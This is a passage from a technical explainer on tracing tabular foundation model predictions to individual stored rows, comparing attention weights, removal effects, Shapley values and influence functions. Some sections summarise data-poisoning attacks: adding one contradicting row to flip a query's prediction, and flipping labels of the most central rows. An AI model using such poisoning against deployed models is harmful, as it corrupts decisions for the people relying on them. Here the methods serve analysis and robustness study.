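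This advantage becomes very large when the vote is nearly unanimous. Suppose the probability of illness is 0.99. Deleting an ill patient with a weight of 0.30 lowers it by only 0.004, because almost all of the remaining weight is also on ill patients. Deleting a well patient with a weight of 0.01 raises it by 0.01, more than twice the effect with one-thirtieth of the weight. A doctor who ranked the patients by removal effect would see the few exceptions first and might never see the cases that support the diagnosis.

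The change in loss also shows whether an example helped the prediction. If the new patient turns out to be ill, the log loss, $-\ln p$, is 0.43 with all five stored patients. Removing A raises it to 0.88, so A helped, while removing C lowers it to 0.21, so C made the prediction worse. Computing the loss requires the true label, which a doctor does not have when asking for a diagnosis, so at that point the doctor can only measure the change in the prediction.

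With softmax attention, the same formula works for ProtoAttend's class scores when the model predicts from the prototypes alone. The total score replaces $p$, and the stored example's own score for the class replaces $y_i$. Unlike softmax attention, sparse attention can bring in a new example when one is deleted. In the earlier case of three stored pictures, sparsemax gave P and Q all the weight and R none. Without P, it gives Q 0.85 and R 0.15. The kNN kernel always replaces a deleted neighbour with the next nearest one, so the prediction stays the same if both have the same label. The replacement had zero weight before the deletion, so a list of weights does not include it.

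### Duplicates and shared credit

Suppose a clerk enters patient A's record twice. Each copy now gets a weight of 0.286, and the probability of illness rises to 0.75. Deleting one copy lowers the probability by 0.10, back to 0.65, without changing the predicted class, but deleting both lowers it by 0.333, to 0.417, and changes the class. Someone who deleted rows only one at a time would therefore conclude that neither copy mattered much.

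Removing examples one at a time can understate their combined influence, even when the examples aren't identical. In the original table, removing A alone lowers the probability by 0.233 and removing B alone lowers it by 0.117, but removing both leaves only healthy patients and lowers it from 0.65 to 0.

Real tables seem to contain a lot of redundancy. *Understanding Context Sampling in TabPFN on Small Tabular Datasets* (2026) describes an experiment with contexts of 128 rows. Duplicating up to 70 per cent of the rows changed the AUC by no more than about 1.5 points on 13 of 15 datasets. Dropping half of the rows lowered the AUC by less than 1 point on the easier datasets, but by 7.6 points on a small sonar dataset. If half the table can be dropped with little loss, removing a typical row must have little effect, whatever its attention weight. These figures are averages over many predictions,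 so individual predictions may have changed more.

Shapley values, which come from game theory, deal with duplicates by testing an example in many smaller tables as well as in the full one. Let $v(S)$ be the prediction from a subset $S$ of the $N$ stored examples. The Shapley value of example $i$ is

$$\phi_i = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{S \,\not\ni\, i} \binom{N-1}{|S|}^{-1}\big[v(S\cup\{i\}) - v(S)\big].$$

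This is the same as adding the examples one at a time in random order and averaging the change in the prediction when example $i$ is added. If the prediction from an empty table is 0.5, the five patients' Shapley values are 0.402, 0.324, −0.255, −0.180 and −0.141. They add up to 0.15, which is the final prediction minus 0.5, whereas removal effects need not add up to this difference. B now matters more than C. When the clerk enters A twice, each copy has a Shapley value of about 0.27, though removing either one changes the prediction by only 0.10.

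*Data Shapley* (2019) introduced Shapley values to machine learning as an equitable way to value training data. The paper argues that deleting one source at a time does not meet the conditions for a fair division. *Efficient Data Shapley for Weighted Nearest Neighbor Algorithms* (2024) explains that Shapley values meet these conditions. An example that never changes the result gets no credit, and two examples that have the same effect on every subset get the same credit.

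Shapley values suit questions about credit, such as how to divide a payment among the owners of the data. They do not show what would happen without patient A, because they average over tables of one, two or three patients, which no hospital would use, and depend partly on an arbitrary prediction for the empty table.

The number of subsets doubles with every additional example, so the direct calculation soon becomes infeasible. *Exact and Certified Data Shapley for Weighted Nearest Neighbor Regression* (Lyu and Peng, 2026) gives a shortcut for models that predict a weighted average of the labels of the $K$ nearest examples. The calculation is difficult because the denominator of this average changes with the subset. The method rounds the weights to a fixed set of levels and groups together all subsets whose nearest examples have the same total weight, and therefore the same denominator. Since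 the formula needs only sums over subsets, a few running totals for each group are enough.

With five neighbours, the shortcut takes 8.5 seconds to value 100,000 stored examples for one query. Sampling random orders for the same length of time becomes much less accurate as the table grows. With ten validation queries, the Kendall's τ between the sampled and exact rankings was 0.93 for 150 stored examples and 0.34 for 100,000. The shortcut assumes that each example's weight depends only on its own distance from the query, which is not true when stored examples attend to one another.

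### When deleting one row changes the others

In TabPFN-3 and similar models, the formula for removing a vote gives only an estimate of the effect of removing a stored example, because removing the example can also change the encodings and scores of the other rows.

Nguyen, Chesneau and Bhan (2026), in *The Standardization Trap*, tested whether stored examples affect each other's weights. Their example is predicting a house price from nearby sales. A model could weight each sale by the location and the building, then average the prices. Or the weights could also depend on the prices themselves, so that an unusually high price counts less if it stands alone than if the neighbouring houses show the same pattern. In the second case, changing one house's price changes how much the other houses count.

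To tell the two apart, the researchers measured how sensitive a prediction is to one label and whether that sensitivity changes when another label changes. An ordinary second derivative can give the wrong answer because tabular models rescale the labels to a fixed mean and spread before the network receives them, and the derivative also reflects combinations of labels that the network never receives. Nguyen and colleagues therefore derived a measure that depends only on rescaled labels and is zero whenever each label acts independently of the others.

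The measure was above zero for all five models tested, including TabPFN-3, on all four regression datasets. Between 23 and 92 per cent of the departure from fixed weights came from labels changing one another's influence. In randomly initialised copies of the networks the figure was at most 3.4 per cent, so the models evidently learn this behaviour in training. About 85 per cent of the measured interaction passed through the attention scores. Fixed weights are still a reasonable approximation, explaining a median of 72 per cent of the variation in predictions when the labels were redrawn.

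The contexts in these tests had only 256 rows, and the regression version of TabPFN-3 has no weighted vote. *Targeted In-Context Poisoning of Tabular Foundation Models* (Alparslan, 2026) measures the vote itself in TabPFN-3.5 on 30 two-class datasets. The weights, averaged over the model's eight estimators, matched the predicted probabilities to within 0.0001, so they do reproduce this model's vote.

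Alparslan added one row to the context with a label that contradicted the model's prediction for a query, and looked at the cases in which the prediction then changed. In these cases, the added row received an average of 31 per cent of the attention weight. The share held by the other rows of its class rose from 11 to 45 per cent, bringing the class total to about 76 per cent.

A user who applied the simple formula to the average weights with the added row present would calculate that removing the row leaves its class with $0.45/0.69$, or about 65 per cent, and conclude that the prediction did not depend on it. Without the row, that class actually had 11 per cent. Most of the row's effect came from the weight that other rows gained when it was present. Alparslan chose the added row to have an unusually large effect, so ordinary rows probably affect other rows' weights less. But even the row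 with the largest weight in the table can matter far more than its weight suggests.

For the same reason, setting a row's weight to zero in the last step is not the same as deleting the row. *Tabular Foundation Models for Weighted Regression and Classification* (2026) describes a version of TabPFN-3.5 that comes closer to deletion. The user gives each row a weight that adjusts its attention in every head of every layer. If the weight is zero, no other row or query can use the row at any stage. Values between zero and one let the user remove a row gradually and watch the prediction change.

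### Estimating removal effects with TICDA

Removing each row of a 4,096-row table in turn to measure its effect on the prediction takes 4,096 runs of the model. *TICDA* (Benihaddadene, Bhan and colleagues, 2026) introduces a method that estimates all these effects from a single run.

TICDA takes the encodings that a tabular foundation model computes for its rows and fits a simple linear model to predict the labels from them. The researchers divide the effect of deleting a row on this linear model into two parts. The first is refitting, in which the deleted row no longer helps determine the coefficients. The second is re-encoding, in which the foundation model would encode the remaining rows and the query differently. TICDA accounts for refitting, which needs only some quick algebra, but leaves out re-encoding, which needs a new run of the foundation model for every deletion.

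Benihaddadene and colleagues checked this simplification on four datasets with the model TabICL. They deleted single rows, reran the encoder and measured how far the other encodings moved, relative to their length.

| Rows in the context | Median change in the other rows' encodings |
|---|---|
| 512 | 2.90% |
| 1,024 | 1.73% |
| 2,048 | 0.89% |
| 4,096 | 0.48% |
| 8,192 | 0.24% |

The researchers conclude that the simplification is reasonable for large tables. But a row's own vote also matters less as the table grows. With 4,096 rows, an equal share of the weight is only 0.024 per cent. The effects of re-encoding and of the vote both shrink roughly in proportion to the number of rows, so a larger table doesn't necessarily make re-encoding less important compared with the vote. A shift of half a per cent in thousands of encodings at once could still add up. The researchers also took the encodings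 from TabICL before its 12 in-context layers, where the rows attend to one another, so the measurements leave out any further change those layers produce.

The score for the effect of row $i$ on query $q$ is

$$s_{iq} = \big(m_q^\top H^{-1} m_i\big)\,\big(r_q \cdot r_i\big), \qquad H = M^\top M + \lambda I.$$

Here $m_i$ and $m_q$ are the encodings, and $M$ contains the encodings of all the stored rows. The vectors $r_i$ and $r_q$ are the linear model's errors on the row and the query, and $\lambda$ controls a penalty on large coefficients. A positive score means that giving the row more weight would reduce the loss on the query.

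The first bracket compares two encodings, much as an attention score does, and the second compares errors, which depend on the labels. If two stored patients had identical encodings but opposite labels, attention would give them the same weight, while TICDA could give one a positive score and the other a negative one. Removal effects can also differ in sign in this way, as B and C showed. The TICDA score can't be computed for a patient whose diagnosis is still unknown, because the query's error depends on its true label.

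The team tested TICDA on 38 datasets with two foundation models, TabDPT and TabICL, and compared it with exhaustive removal and three other methods. DemoShapley estimates Shapley values, here from eight random orders of the rows. *DETAIL* (2024) presents a related score for worked examples in language-model prompts. Integrated gradients adds up how the prediction responds as a blank entry gradually turns into the row. The team calculated the rank correlation between each method's scores and the results of exhaustive removal. They also gave 20 per cent of the stored rows wrong labels and used AUC to measure how well each method identified those rows.

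| Method | TabDPT: correlation with removal | TabDPT: AUC for wrong labels | TabICL: correlation with removal | TabICL: AUC for wrong labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exhaustive removal | – | 0.90 | – | 0.80 |
| DemoShapley | 0.91 | 0.88 | 0.65 | 0.76 |
| TICDA | 0.79 | 0.88 | 0.67 | 0.89 |
| DETAIL | −0.06 | 0.47 | −0.11 | 0.37 |

The correlations compare each method with exhaustive removal, so exhaustive removal has no correlation listed. Its scores of 0.90 and 0.80 are for finding wrong labels. These scores can be below 1 even when the measurement is correct, because a wrongly labelled row may do little harm if other rows outweigh it. TICDA took about two to three seconds per dataset, while exhaustive removal and DemoShapley took hundreds of times longer. Integrated gradients, which the table omits, was also slow, and its correlation with removal on TabDPT was only 0.20.

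The correlation of 0.67 is less relevant to a user's question than it seems because it is for self-influence, a version of the score that treats each stored row as its own query and measures how much the row affects the prediction of its own label. Scoring rows by their average effect on other queries lowered the correlation on TabICL to 0.33. Self-influence is large for rows whose labels don't fit the rest of the table. A fifth of the labels were wrong, so some of the agreement with removal may come simply from telling wrong labels from right ones. The reference used for comparison is also not entirely clear. The main text describes exhaustive removal with a full rerun, but an appendix mentions a version that keeps the encodings fixed, which would leave out re-encoding.

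The scores seem to identify rows that are worth removing as a group. The team used TabICL to rank rows by their average effect on a validation set, then deleted the lowest-ranked half from the context of TabPFN-3. Balanced accuracy, the average accuracy over the classes, rose from 59.0 to 64.4 per cent. Deleting a random half lowered it to 56.6 per cent.

### Comparing attention weights with removal effects

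Benihaddadene and colleagues did not include attention weights in their comparison, although TabPFN-3 provides them without extra computation. A rank correlation between attention weights and the results of exhaustive removal would show how far a user could rely on the weights. Researchers do not seem to have published such a comparison for any tabular foundation model.

In *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry (2025) wanted to identify the parts of a text that led a language model to give a particular answer. They count a sentence as influential if deleting it from the input makes the answer less likely. To test a set of scores, they delete many random groups of sentences and check whether the total score of the remaining sentences predicts the probability of the original answer. They also delete the highest-scoring sentences and measure how far the probability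 falls.

Averaging the attention weights over all heads and layers gave poor results for some models because individual heads differ too much. In one example, a model has to find a kicker's shortest field goal in a report of an American football game. One head gives large weights to the three field-goal distances, while two others give large weights to apparently unrelated parts of the report.

Cohen-Wang and colleagues then learned a coefficient for each head, chosen to best predict the effects of deletions on a set of training texts. With these coefficients, the attention weights identified influential text about as well as methods that perform many deletions for every new answer, and used far less computation. So attention weights can help predict the effects of removal, but the researchers needed actual deletions to learn which heads were informative. A similar calibration might work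 for a tabular foundation model, using all its layers instead of only the final vote.

Attempts to shorten a tabular model's context provide less direct evidence. *Test-Time Compute for Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) describes a method that ranks the training rows by the attention each query gives them and keeps the top rows. It then groups queries with similar selections and gives TabPFN-3 only the rows selected for at least one query in the group. On one dataset with 900,000 training rows, this raised the log loss from 0.0151 to 0.2302, which means that the typical probability the model gave to the correct class fell from about 98.5 to 79.4 per cent. The rows with little attention must have mattered a lot as a group on that dataset, even if no single one did. The selection may also have changed the proportions of the classes, which would by itself distort a vote among the rows. The paper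 also tests a variant that restores the original proportions.

### Effects that remain in the parameters

Models such as ModernNCA and ProtoAttend train their encoders on the stored examples, so even a complete rerun of the prediction without one example leaves that example's effect on the encoder in place. Retraining the model without the example tests its influence directly, but doing this for every stored example usually takes too much compute.

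Influence functions estimate the result without retraining. Statisticians developed them in the 1970s, and Koh and Liang applied them to modern machine learning in 2017. Barshan, Brunet and Dziugaite (2020), in *RelatIF*, set out the calculation. Suppose that training minimises the average loss over $n$ examples. Deleting example $i$ means reducing its weight in that average from $1/n$ to zero. The estimated change in the loss on a query is

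$$\Delta \approx \frac{1}{n}\; g_q^\top H^{-1} g_i.$$

The gradient $g_i$ describes how the example's loss changes with the parameters, and so how the example pulls on them during training. Removing the example removes this pull. The Hessian matrix $H$ describes the curvature of the average loss, and its inverse converts the missing pull into a movement of the parameters. The query's gradient $g_q$ then converts that movement into a change in the query's loss. TICDA applies the same formula to its linear model.

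Influence functions measure the effect of a tiny change in an example's weight and assume that the effect continues in a straight line until the weight reaches zero. In the weighted vote, extrapolating from a small proportional change in the unnormalised weight of example $i$ gives an estimated removal effect of $a_i(p-y_i)$, which is the exact effect without the division by $1-a_i$. For patient E, with a weight of 0.05, the estimate is 0.033 and the true effect is 0.034. For patient A, the estimate is −0.14 and the true effect is −0.233, a large enough error that a reader relying on the estimate would wrongly conclude that the prediction stays above one half. Influence functions are therefore most reliable for examples that individually have little effect on the prediction.

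Barshan and colleagues found that the most influential training examples are often outliers or mislabeled, because these have large gradients, and that the same examples recur across many queries. The top five examples for each of 10,000 test photographs included only 4,869 different pictures out of a possible 50,000. On average, the network gave the correct label of these pictures a probability of 0.51. The researchers' alternative, RelatIF, divides an example's influence by its overall effect on the model. It selected 26,430 different pictures, with an average probability of 0.93 for the correct label. An attention list usually contains cases that resemble the query, so it may have little in common with a list of influential examples even if both are correct.

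Representer points, the other method that Arık and Pfister compared with ProtoAttend, come from Yeh and colleagues (2018). They apply to the last linear layer of a network that trained with a penalty $\lambda$ on the squared size of that layer's weights. When training has converged, the pull of the data and the pull of the penalty cancel. Solving that balance for the weights turns the layer's output for a query into a sum over the $n$ training examples:

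$$\sum_i \alpha_i\,(f_i \cdot f_q), \qquad \alpha_i = -\frac{1}{2\lambda n}\,\frac{\partial L_i}{\partial z_i}.$$

Here $f_i$ and $f_q$ are the encodings that enter the last layer, $z_i$ is the layer's output for example $i$, and $L_i$ is the loss on that example. The dot product acts as an attention score, and the coefficient $\alpha_i$ acts as a value vector that is large for examples the network still predicts badly. So an ordinary classifier with no database has something like attention over its training set.

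Irie, Csordás and Schmidhuber (2022), in *The Dual Form of Neural Networks Revisited*, describe a related result that doesn't require convergence and applies to any linear layer trained by gradient descent. The mathematics goes back to the 1960s. Each training step $t$ adds to the layer's weight matrix the product of an error signal $e_t$ and the input $x_t$ that the layer received at that step. If the layer started with the matrix $W_0$, its output for a new input $x$ is

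$$Wx = W_0x + \sum_{t=1}^{T} (x_t \cdot x)\,e_t.$$

The sum has the form of attention, with the new input as the query, the training inputs as the keys and the error signals as the values. There is no softmax, so the weights $x_t \cdot x$ can be negative and do not have to sum to one. An example appears once for each time training used it, and Irie and colleagues point out that every training step remains in the sum. They used the weights to visualise which training examples small image classifiers and language models draw on.

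The decomposition is exact, but even with attention weights for the entire training history, its terms don't measure how the output would change if the layer were retrained without an example. Suppose a layer has a single weight that starts at 0 and is trained for one step on each of two identical examples with input 1 and target 1. With squared error and a learning rate of 0.5, the first step adds 0.5 to the weight. This halves the error, so the second step adds only 0.25. For a query of 1, the output is 0.75, and the sum attributes 0.5 to the first example and 0.25 to the second. But retraining without either one gives an output of 0.5, so removing either example lowers the output by 0.25. The first example's effect is smaller than its term because, without it, the second example would have produced a larger error signal.

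### Retraining as the standard of comparison

*Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026) notes that researchers usually justify improvements in training-data attribution by how well the attribution scores agree with the results of retraining. One common test is to retrain a model on random subsets of the data and check whether the scores predict the retrained models' outputs.

For large language models, this agreement can be weak. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) cites several studies in which influence estimates poorly matched the effects of actually filtering or reweighting the training data. *Under the Influence* (Sindlinger, Güven et al., 2026) gives some of the reasons. Influence functions assume that training has reached a true minimum of the loss, which networks rarely do. The usual fixes change what the method estimates. Even an exact calculation of the effect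 of leaving out one example would depend heavily on random choices in training and would tend to miss effects that examples have only as a group, as with the two copies of patient A.

In their own experiment, they removed whole groups of sentences. They chose a property, such as a grammatical construction or a fact like Warsaw being the capital of Poland, and trained one language model on all the data and another without the sentences that contain it. They kept the test cases that only the model trained on all the data got right, which indicates that it had learned the property from those sentences. Then they checked whether three influence methods ranked the removed sentences highly. On average, the top-ranked sentences were relevant, but they did not always contain the property, and the results varied with the property, the method and the size of the model.

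*Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining* (2026) argues that attribution should instead be judged by whether it leads to better decisions about training data. That standard may suit a company choosing what to train on, but it is less helpful to a patient who wants to know whether a model still uses their record.

The effect of deleting that patient's record depends on the model. If a hospital deletes the record from the table it gives to TabPFN-3, and never trained the model on its own data, the record can no longer affect any new prediction. If it deletes the record from ModernNCA's database, the record no longer contributes directly to predictions, but the encoder that places every other patient still reflects the deleted data.

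Deleting an example from the database can move a prediction in the opposite direction from also retraining the encoder without it. With the existing encoder, deleting patient A lowers the new patient's predicted probability of illness from 0.65 to 0.417. An encoder retrained without A might place the new patient much closer to B. If B then received 0.70 of the weight, the probability would rise to 0.70.

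## Intervening on attention in models not designed to vote

Prior Labs designed the TabPFN-3 classifier to end in a weighted vote. Most tabular foundation models have no such step. They attend to the stored rows in many layers, blending vectors each time, and a final network turns the query's last encoding into a prediction. Training could still have produced a model whose attention behaves like a vote at some layer, and a user could then identify the decisive rows from that layer's attention.

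An early model of this kind was the Non-Parametric Transformer of 2021. Kossen and colleagues reported that, on partly artificial data, it learned to look up information in other rows. This shows that other rows can matter, but not which ones mattered for a given prediction. The model ran out of memory at about 8,000 rows, so the researchers split larger tables into random batches. A row outside the query's batch could not receive any weight, however relevant it was.

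*A Mechanistic Study of Tabular Foundation Models* (Biloš, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) looked for a hidden vote in three newer models that predict almost equally well. On 49 classification datasets with 150 to 2,000 rows each, TabPFNv2 is right 85.4 per cent of the time, Mitra 86.0 per cent and TabICLv2 86.4 per cent.

### Reading a vote from one layer

TabPFNv2, a predecessor of TabPFN-3, gives every cell of the table its own encoding. In each of its 12 layers, a cell attends to the other cells in its row and to the cells of other rows in its column. The attention across rows has six heads, so for each column, a single query has 72 sets of weights over the stored rows.

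Biloš and colleagues chose layer 9, counting from zero. They used the query's weights on the stored rows to vote over the labels, averaging over the heads as the TabPFN-3 decoder does. TabPFNv2 never computes this vote, so they computed it separately as a surrogate rule, meaning a stand-in for the model, and compared it with the model's output.

The paper's formula for the vote does not include columns, but a related measurement in the appendix uses the label column. For Mitra, which also encodes every cell, the researchers averaged over heads and columns. Using only Mitra's label column made the vote less accurate at every layer, apparently because attention within rows had already mixed the label with the features.

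Averaging can hide strong disagreement between heads. On the diabetes dataset, one TabPFNv2 head's vote had a correlation of 0.98 with the model's probabilities, and another's had a correlation of −0.40. A list of patients taken from the second head alone would tend to favour the diagnosis the model rejected.

On all 49 datasets, the weights are more concentrated at layer 9 than at any other layer. The paper reports an average largest weight of 0.925, which suggests that a single row almost entirely determines most predictions. But it also reports an average entropy of 1.756, equivalent to about six equally weighted rows. These figures cannot both describe the same weights, because a largest weight of 0.925 limits the entropy to about 0.8, even with 1,600 stored rows. The 0.925 may be a maximum over several heads or columns, so it is weak evidence that one row usually dominates.

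### Four conditions for a faithful surrogate

Biloš and colleagues call a surrogate rule faithful if it meets four conditions. One of them uses Cohen's κ, a measure of agreement that corrects for chance agreement and equals 1 when two sets of predictions are identical.

| Condition | Threshold | Result for the layer-9 vote in TabPFNv2 |
|---|---|---|
| The rule's probabilities correlate with the model's | At least 0.85 | 0.89 on average |
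| The rule is about as accurate as the model | Within 3 points | 5.0 points worse on average |
| The rule and the model predict the same classes | κ of at least 0.8 | Met with up to eight classes, borderline with ten |
| The rule still matches the model after an intervention that keeps only the parts it names | Pass or fail | Reported as a pass, but on the basis of a different intervention |

The paper states that TabPFNv2 meets the joint criterion on 40 of the 49 datasets. According to the appendix, that count covers only the conditions on correlation and accuracy.

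The correlation falls as the number of classes rises. It averages 0.93 with two classes, 0.88 with three to eight, and 0.80 with ten. The researchers suggest that with many classes, the feed-forward networks in the last three layers supply information that the vote leaves out.

A high correlation also doesn't mean that the vote gives the right probabilities. Suppose the vote were always a quarter as far from 0.5 as the model's probability. A patient with a 0.90 probability of illness would get a vote of 0.60, yet the correlation across patients would be 1. Something similar happens in TabPFNv2. Calibration error, the average gap between stated probabilities and how often the predictions are right, is 0.043 for the model and 0.201 for the vote. Adding up the weights usually gives the model's class but, unlike in TabPFN-3, often gives a different probability.

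### Why the average gap is five points

The appendix defines the accuracy condition as an average over all 49 datasets. TabPFNv2 fails this condition, because its vote is right 80.4 per cent of the time and the model itself 85.4 per cent. The paper says that Mitra falls short of the standard because its vote is 4.5 points less accurate than the model, but the gap for TabPFNv2 is larger, at 5 points.

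The likely reason is the datasets with ten classes. For datasets with two to eight classes, the appendix gives a gap of about 2 points. Eight of the 49 datasets have ten classes, most of them collections of handwritten digits. For the overall average to reach 5.0 points, the gap on those eight must be around 20 points:

$$\frac{41 \times 2 + 8 \times 20}{49} \approx 4.9$$

That is hard to reconcile with the appendix, which marks the accuracy condition on ten-class datasets as borderline, but it is consistent with a separate check on one of the digit datasets, where the vote and the model chose the same class for only 79 per cent of queries.

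The count of 40 datasets is therefore compatible with the average gap. The vote is a good guide to TabPFNv2's prediction on most tables with a few classes, but on tables with ten classes, the rows with the most weight at layer 9 can have a different label from the one the model predicts.

### What happens when the weights are made uniform

To test whether the model depends on these weights, Biloš and colleagues replaced every weight at layer 9 with $1/N$ and left the remaining layers unchanged. Accuracy on ten datasets fell from 87.4 to 48.8 per cent. Always guessing the most common class gives about 50 per cent accuracy on the full set of 49 datasets.

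A model that votes at layer 9 would behave this way, because its vote would no longer depend on the query. The result shows that TabPFNv2 needs the differences between the weights at this layer, but leaves open whether the weights and labels are all it needs.

Other parts of the network are just as necessary. When the researchers switched off any one of the 12 feed-forward networks, accuracy on the same ten datasets fell to 41.5 per cent. Such a drop does not show that the missing component makes the prediction by itself, and the appendix accordingly describes attention at layer 9 as "necessary but not sufficient".

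A collapse can also occur when the information is still present but the later layers can no longer use it. In a related experiment, the researchers trained a probe, a simple classifier that predicts the class from a layer's encodings. After they disabled the feed-forward network in layer 9, the probe's accuracy fell from 78.0 to 45.1 per cent. But in a test on 11 datasets, a probe trained after the same change lost only 6.3 points, so most of the information about the class had survived in a form that the original probe could not use. Uniform attention could disrupt layers 10 and 11 in a similar way, by giving them blended encodings unlike any in training.

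The remaining condition for a faithful surrogate was meant to address sufficiency. The appendix gives the example of making attention uniform everywhere except layer 9 and checking that the vote still matches the model. But the result it lists for TabPFNv2 comes from the opposite intervention, which makes layer 9 uniform and leaves the other layers alone. Even the test as defined would be hard to interpret, because the weights at layer 9 depend on encodings from earlier layers. A fairer test would record the original layer 9 weights and hold them fixed while disrupting attention elsewhere.

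Results from the regression version of TabPFNv2 suggest that such a test would find other routes. A vote with equal weights predicts the same average for every query, so it explains none of the variation in the labels. But when the researchers made attention uniform at layer 9 on ten regression datasets, the share of variation explained fell only from 0.79 to 0.59. They point out that the regression weights are more evenly spread to begin with, so flattening them removes less. That may be why the encodings changed so little, but if the model relied on a vote at this layer, the share should still have dropped to about zero. Its attention is usually sharpest at layers 6 and 7, so it may get much of the label information it needs there.

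### The same accuracy without a vote

TabICLv2 is slightly more accurate than TabPFNv2 but reaches its predictions differently. It compresses each row into a single vector before any row's label enters the main Transformer. The query and the stored rows then exchange information through the Transformer's 12 layers. Biloš and colleagues tried the same simple readouts on each model. For the vote in TabICLv2, they used the layer with the most concentrated attention, chosen separately for each dataset.

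| Readout | TabPFNv2 | Mitra | TabICLv2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model's own | 85.4% | 86.0% | 86.4% |
| Vote by attention weights | 80.4% | 81.5% | 47.0% |
| Vote of the five nearest encodings | 54.7% | 78.9% | 85.6% |
| Nearest class average | 52.3% | 76.9% | 85.4% |

A vote by attention lowers TabICLv2's accuracy by about 40 points, to slightly below that of always guessing the most common class. The model's attention weights are almost unrelated to distance, either between the raw features or between the encodings. After the researchers allowed for similarity in the features, attention did not favour rows of the query's own class on any of the 49 datasets.

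The nearest class average works much better. The rule takes the encodings $h_n$ of the stored rows in the last layer, averages them within each class, and assigns the query to the class with the closest average:

$$\mu_c = \frac{1}{N_c}\sum_{n:\,y_n=c} h_n, \qquad \hat y = \arg\min_c \lVert h_q - \mu_c\rVert$$

Here $N_c$ is the number of stored rows in class $c$ and $h_q$ is the query's encoding. The rule chooses the same class as TabICLv2 for 92 per cent of queries. Like the vote in TabPFNv2, the rule matches the model's predicted classes much better than the model's probabilities.

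Under this rule, no short list of rows decides a prediction. In Kalfon's heart dataset, 89 of the 200 training patients had the disease, so each would contribute 1/89 of the average for that class. But the five nearest encodings, which are a short list, agree with TabICLv2 slightly more often than this rule does, for 94 per cent of queries. When the rows of each class form a tight cluster, the nearest rows and the nearest average nearly always belong to the same class. The model's predictions then give little reason to prefer the five nearest patients to all 89 as the explanation.

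TabICLv2 still depends on its attention. Making attention uniform in any one of the tested layers lowered accuracy by at most 2.3 points on average, but making it uniform in all 12 layers lowered accuracy from 86.2 to 57.2 per cent. This is the clearest evidence that a large drop under uniform attention doesn't show that a model's attention weights act as votes, because TabICLv2's weights are useless as votes. Attention seems to help TabICLv2 arrange the encodings so that the classes separate, with no single layer being essential.

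TabPFNv2 and TabICLv2 choose the same class for 93 per cent of queries, but attention weights are a reasonable guide to one model's predictions and a misleading guide to the other's. A hospital could not discover this difference by comparing the models' accuracy, or even their predictions for each patient.

The right layer can also differ between versions of the same model. In the first release of Mitra, the vote works well at layer 9. In version 1.1, which has the same architecture but different training data, it works best at the last layer, and at layer 9 it is about 7.7 points less accurate. An explanation tool that reads a fixed layer would therefore need a new check after every update.

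### Flipping the labels of central rows

If a model predicts by a vote, giving wrong labels to the rows that attract the most weight should damage its predictions. Biloš and colleagues tested this with an attack they call hub poisoning, which flips the labels of the most central 15 per cent of stored rows, meaning those closest to the other rows. They ran it on 24 datasets and also trained two methods without attention on the same flipped labels. These were XGBoost, which builds a collection of decision trees, and a small ordinary neural network.

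| Model | Change in accuracy after the flips (points) |
|---|---|
| XGBoost | −4.8 |
| TabPFNv2 | −3.7 |
| TabICLv2 | −3.3 |
| Mitra | −2.8 |
| Ordinary neural network | −2.8 |

The paper presents the losses of TabPFNv2 and TabICLv2 under the attack as confirming its account of their readouts, because both models lost more than the ordinary network. The differences are only 0.9 and 0.5 points, and the uncertainty ranges overlap heavily. XGBoost lost more than any of the three foundation models. The attack also doesn't distinguish a vote from a class average, since TabPFNv2 and TabICLv2 lost nearly the same amount. The appendix describes the attack as targeting the use of labels from nearby rows, which both readouts share.

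So the attack confirms that wrong labels in crowded parts of a table do harm, as they do in most classifiers. The paper doesn't include an attack that flips the same number of randomly chosen labels, so it isn't clear how much of the harm comes from the rows being central.

The attack also selects rows by their position in the whole table, not by the weight a query gives them. A more specific test would flip the labels of the few rows with the most weight at layer 9 for one query, then flip the labels of equally many similar rows with little weight. If TabPFNv2 relies on a vote, flipping the high-weight rows should change its prediction far more often. In TabICLv2, the choice of rows should make little difference. Alparslan's experiment with TabPFN-3.5 came closer to this test because it targeted one query at a time, but it added a row instead of relabelling existing ones.

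Biloš and colleagues say that their readout rules "are not claims about internal computation" but simple descriptions that reproduce each model's input-output behaviour. They make a stronger claim in their abstract, that causal intervention confirms each readout. Their evidence fits the more modest position. The vote usually matches TabPFNv2's answer on tables with few classes, and the intervention shows that the model needs the attention weights at layer 9. Neither result establishes that the model reaches its answer by counting the labels of the rows it attends to.

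### What the earlier layers contribute

Distance between the raw features of a row and those of the query explains, on average, only 22 per cent of the variation in the weights at layer 9. Distance between their encodings at layer 8 explains 48 per cent, and several measures of distance combined explain 60 per cent. The layers before the vote therefore do much to determine which patients count as similar.

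The model might even have computed the answer before layer 9. *TabPFN Through The Looking Glass* (Gupta, Sethi and Kumar, 2026) gave TabPFNv2 tables in which the label followed a formula such as $z = a \cdot b + c$. Probes could recover the product $a \cdot b$ from the encodings in the middle layers, and the final answer from layer 5 onwards. The model's own output step could read the answer only from about layer 7 or 8.

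Those were regression tasks with exact formulas, and a probe shows only that information is present, not that the model uses it. Biloš and colleagues found a different pattern on the 49 classification datasets, where their probe was right 46.7 per cent of the time at layer 8 and 78.0 per cent at layer 9. The low score at layer 8 doesn't prove that the class was still undecided there, because the probe misses information that the model can use. At the last layer, the same kind of probe was right only 60.2 per cent of the time, although the model's own final step predicts with 85.4 per cent accuracy.

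Some studies of TabPFN concern attention between columns, which can't identify decisive rows. Hu and Ghelichi (2026), in *Noise Immunity in In-Context Tabular Learning*, made a table of 1,500 rows with two informative features and six random ones. By the last layer, most of the attention between features went to the two informative ones. They averaged their attention maps over all rows, so the maps show which measurements the model attends to, not which patients. *Where Computation Lives Inside TabPFN* describes interventions on the same kind of attention in TabPFN-2.5. On two artificial regression tasks, one head mattered two to five times as much as the others, and the layer where it mattered most changed with the task. If attention between rows shifts in the same way, reading attention from one fixed layer will work better for some tables than others.

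### A duplicate that helps the other side

A vote is easiest to interpret if each row's score depends only on that row and the query. McCarter (2025), in *What exactly has TabPFN learned to do?*, reports an experiment with the original TabPFN that tests this without looking inside the model. The table has one feature and two rows, a red example at −1 and a green one at +1. If their scores for a query are $s_r$ and $s_g$, a vote with $k$ copies of the red example gives green the probability

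$$p_{\text{green}} = \frac{e^{s_g}}{e^{s_g} + k\,e^{s_r}}.$$

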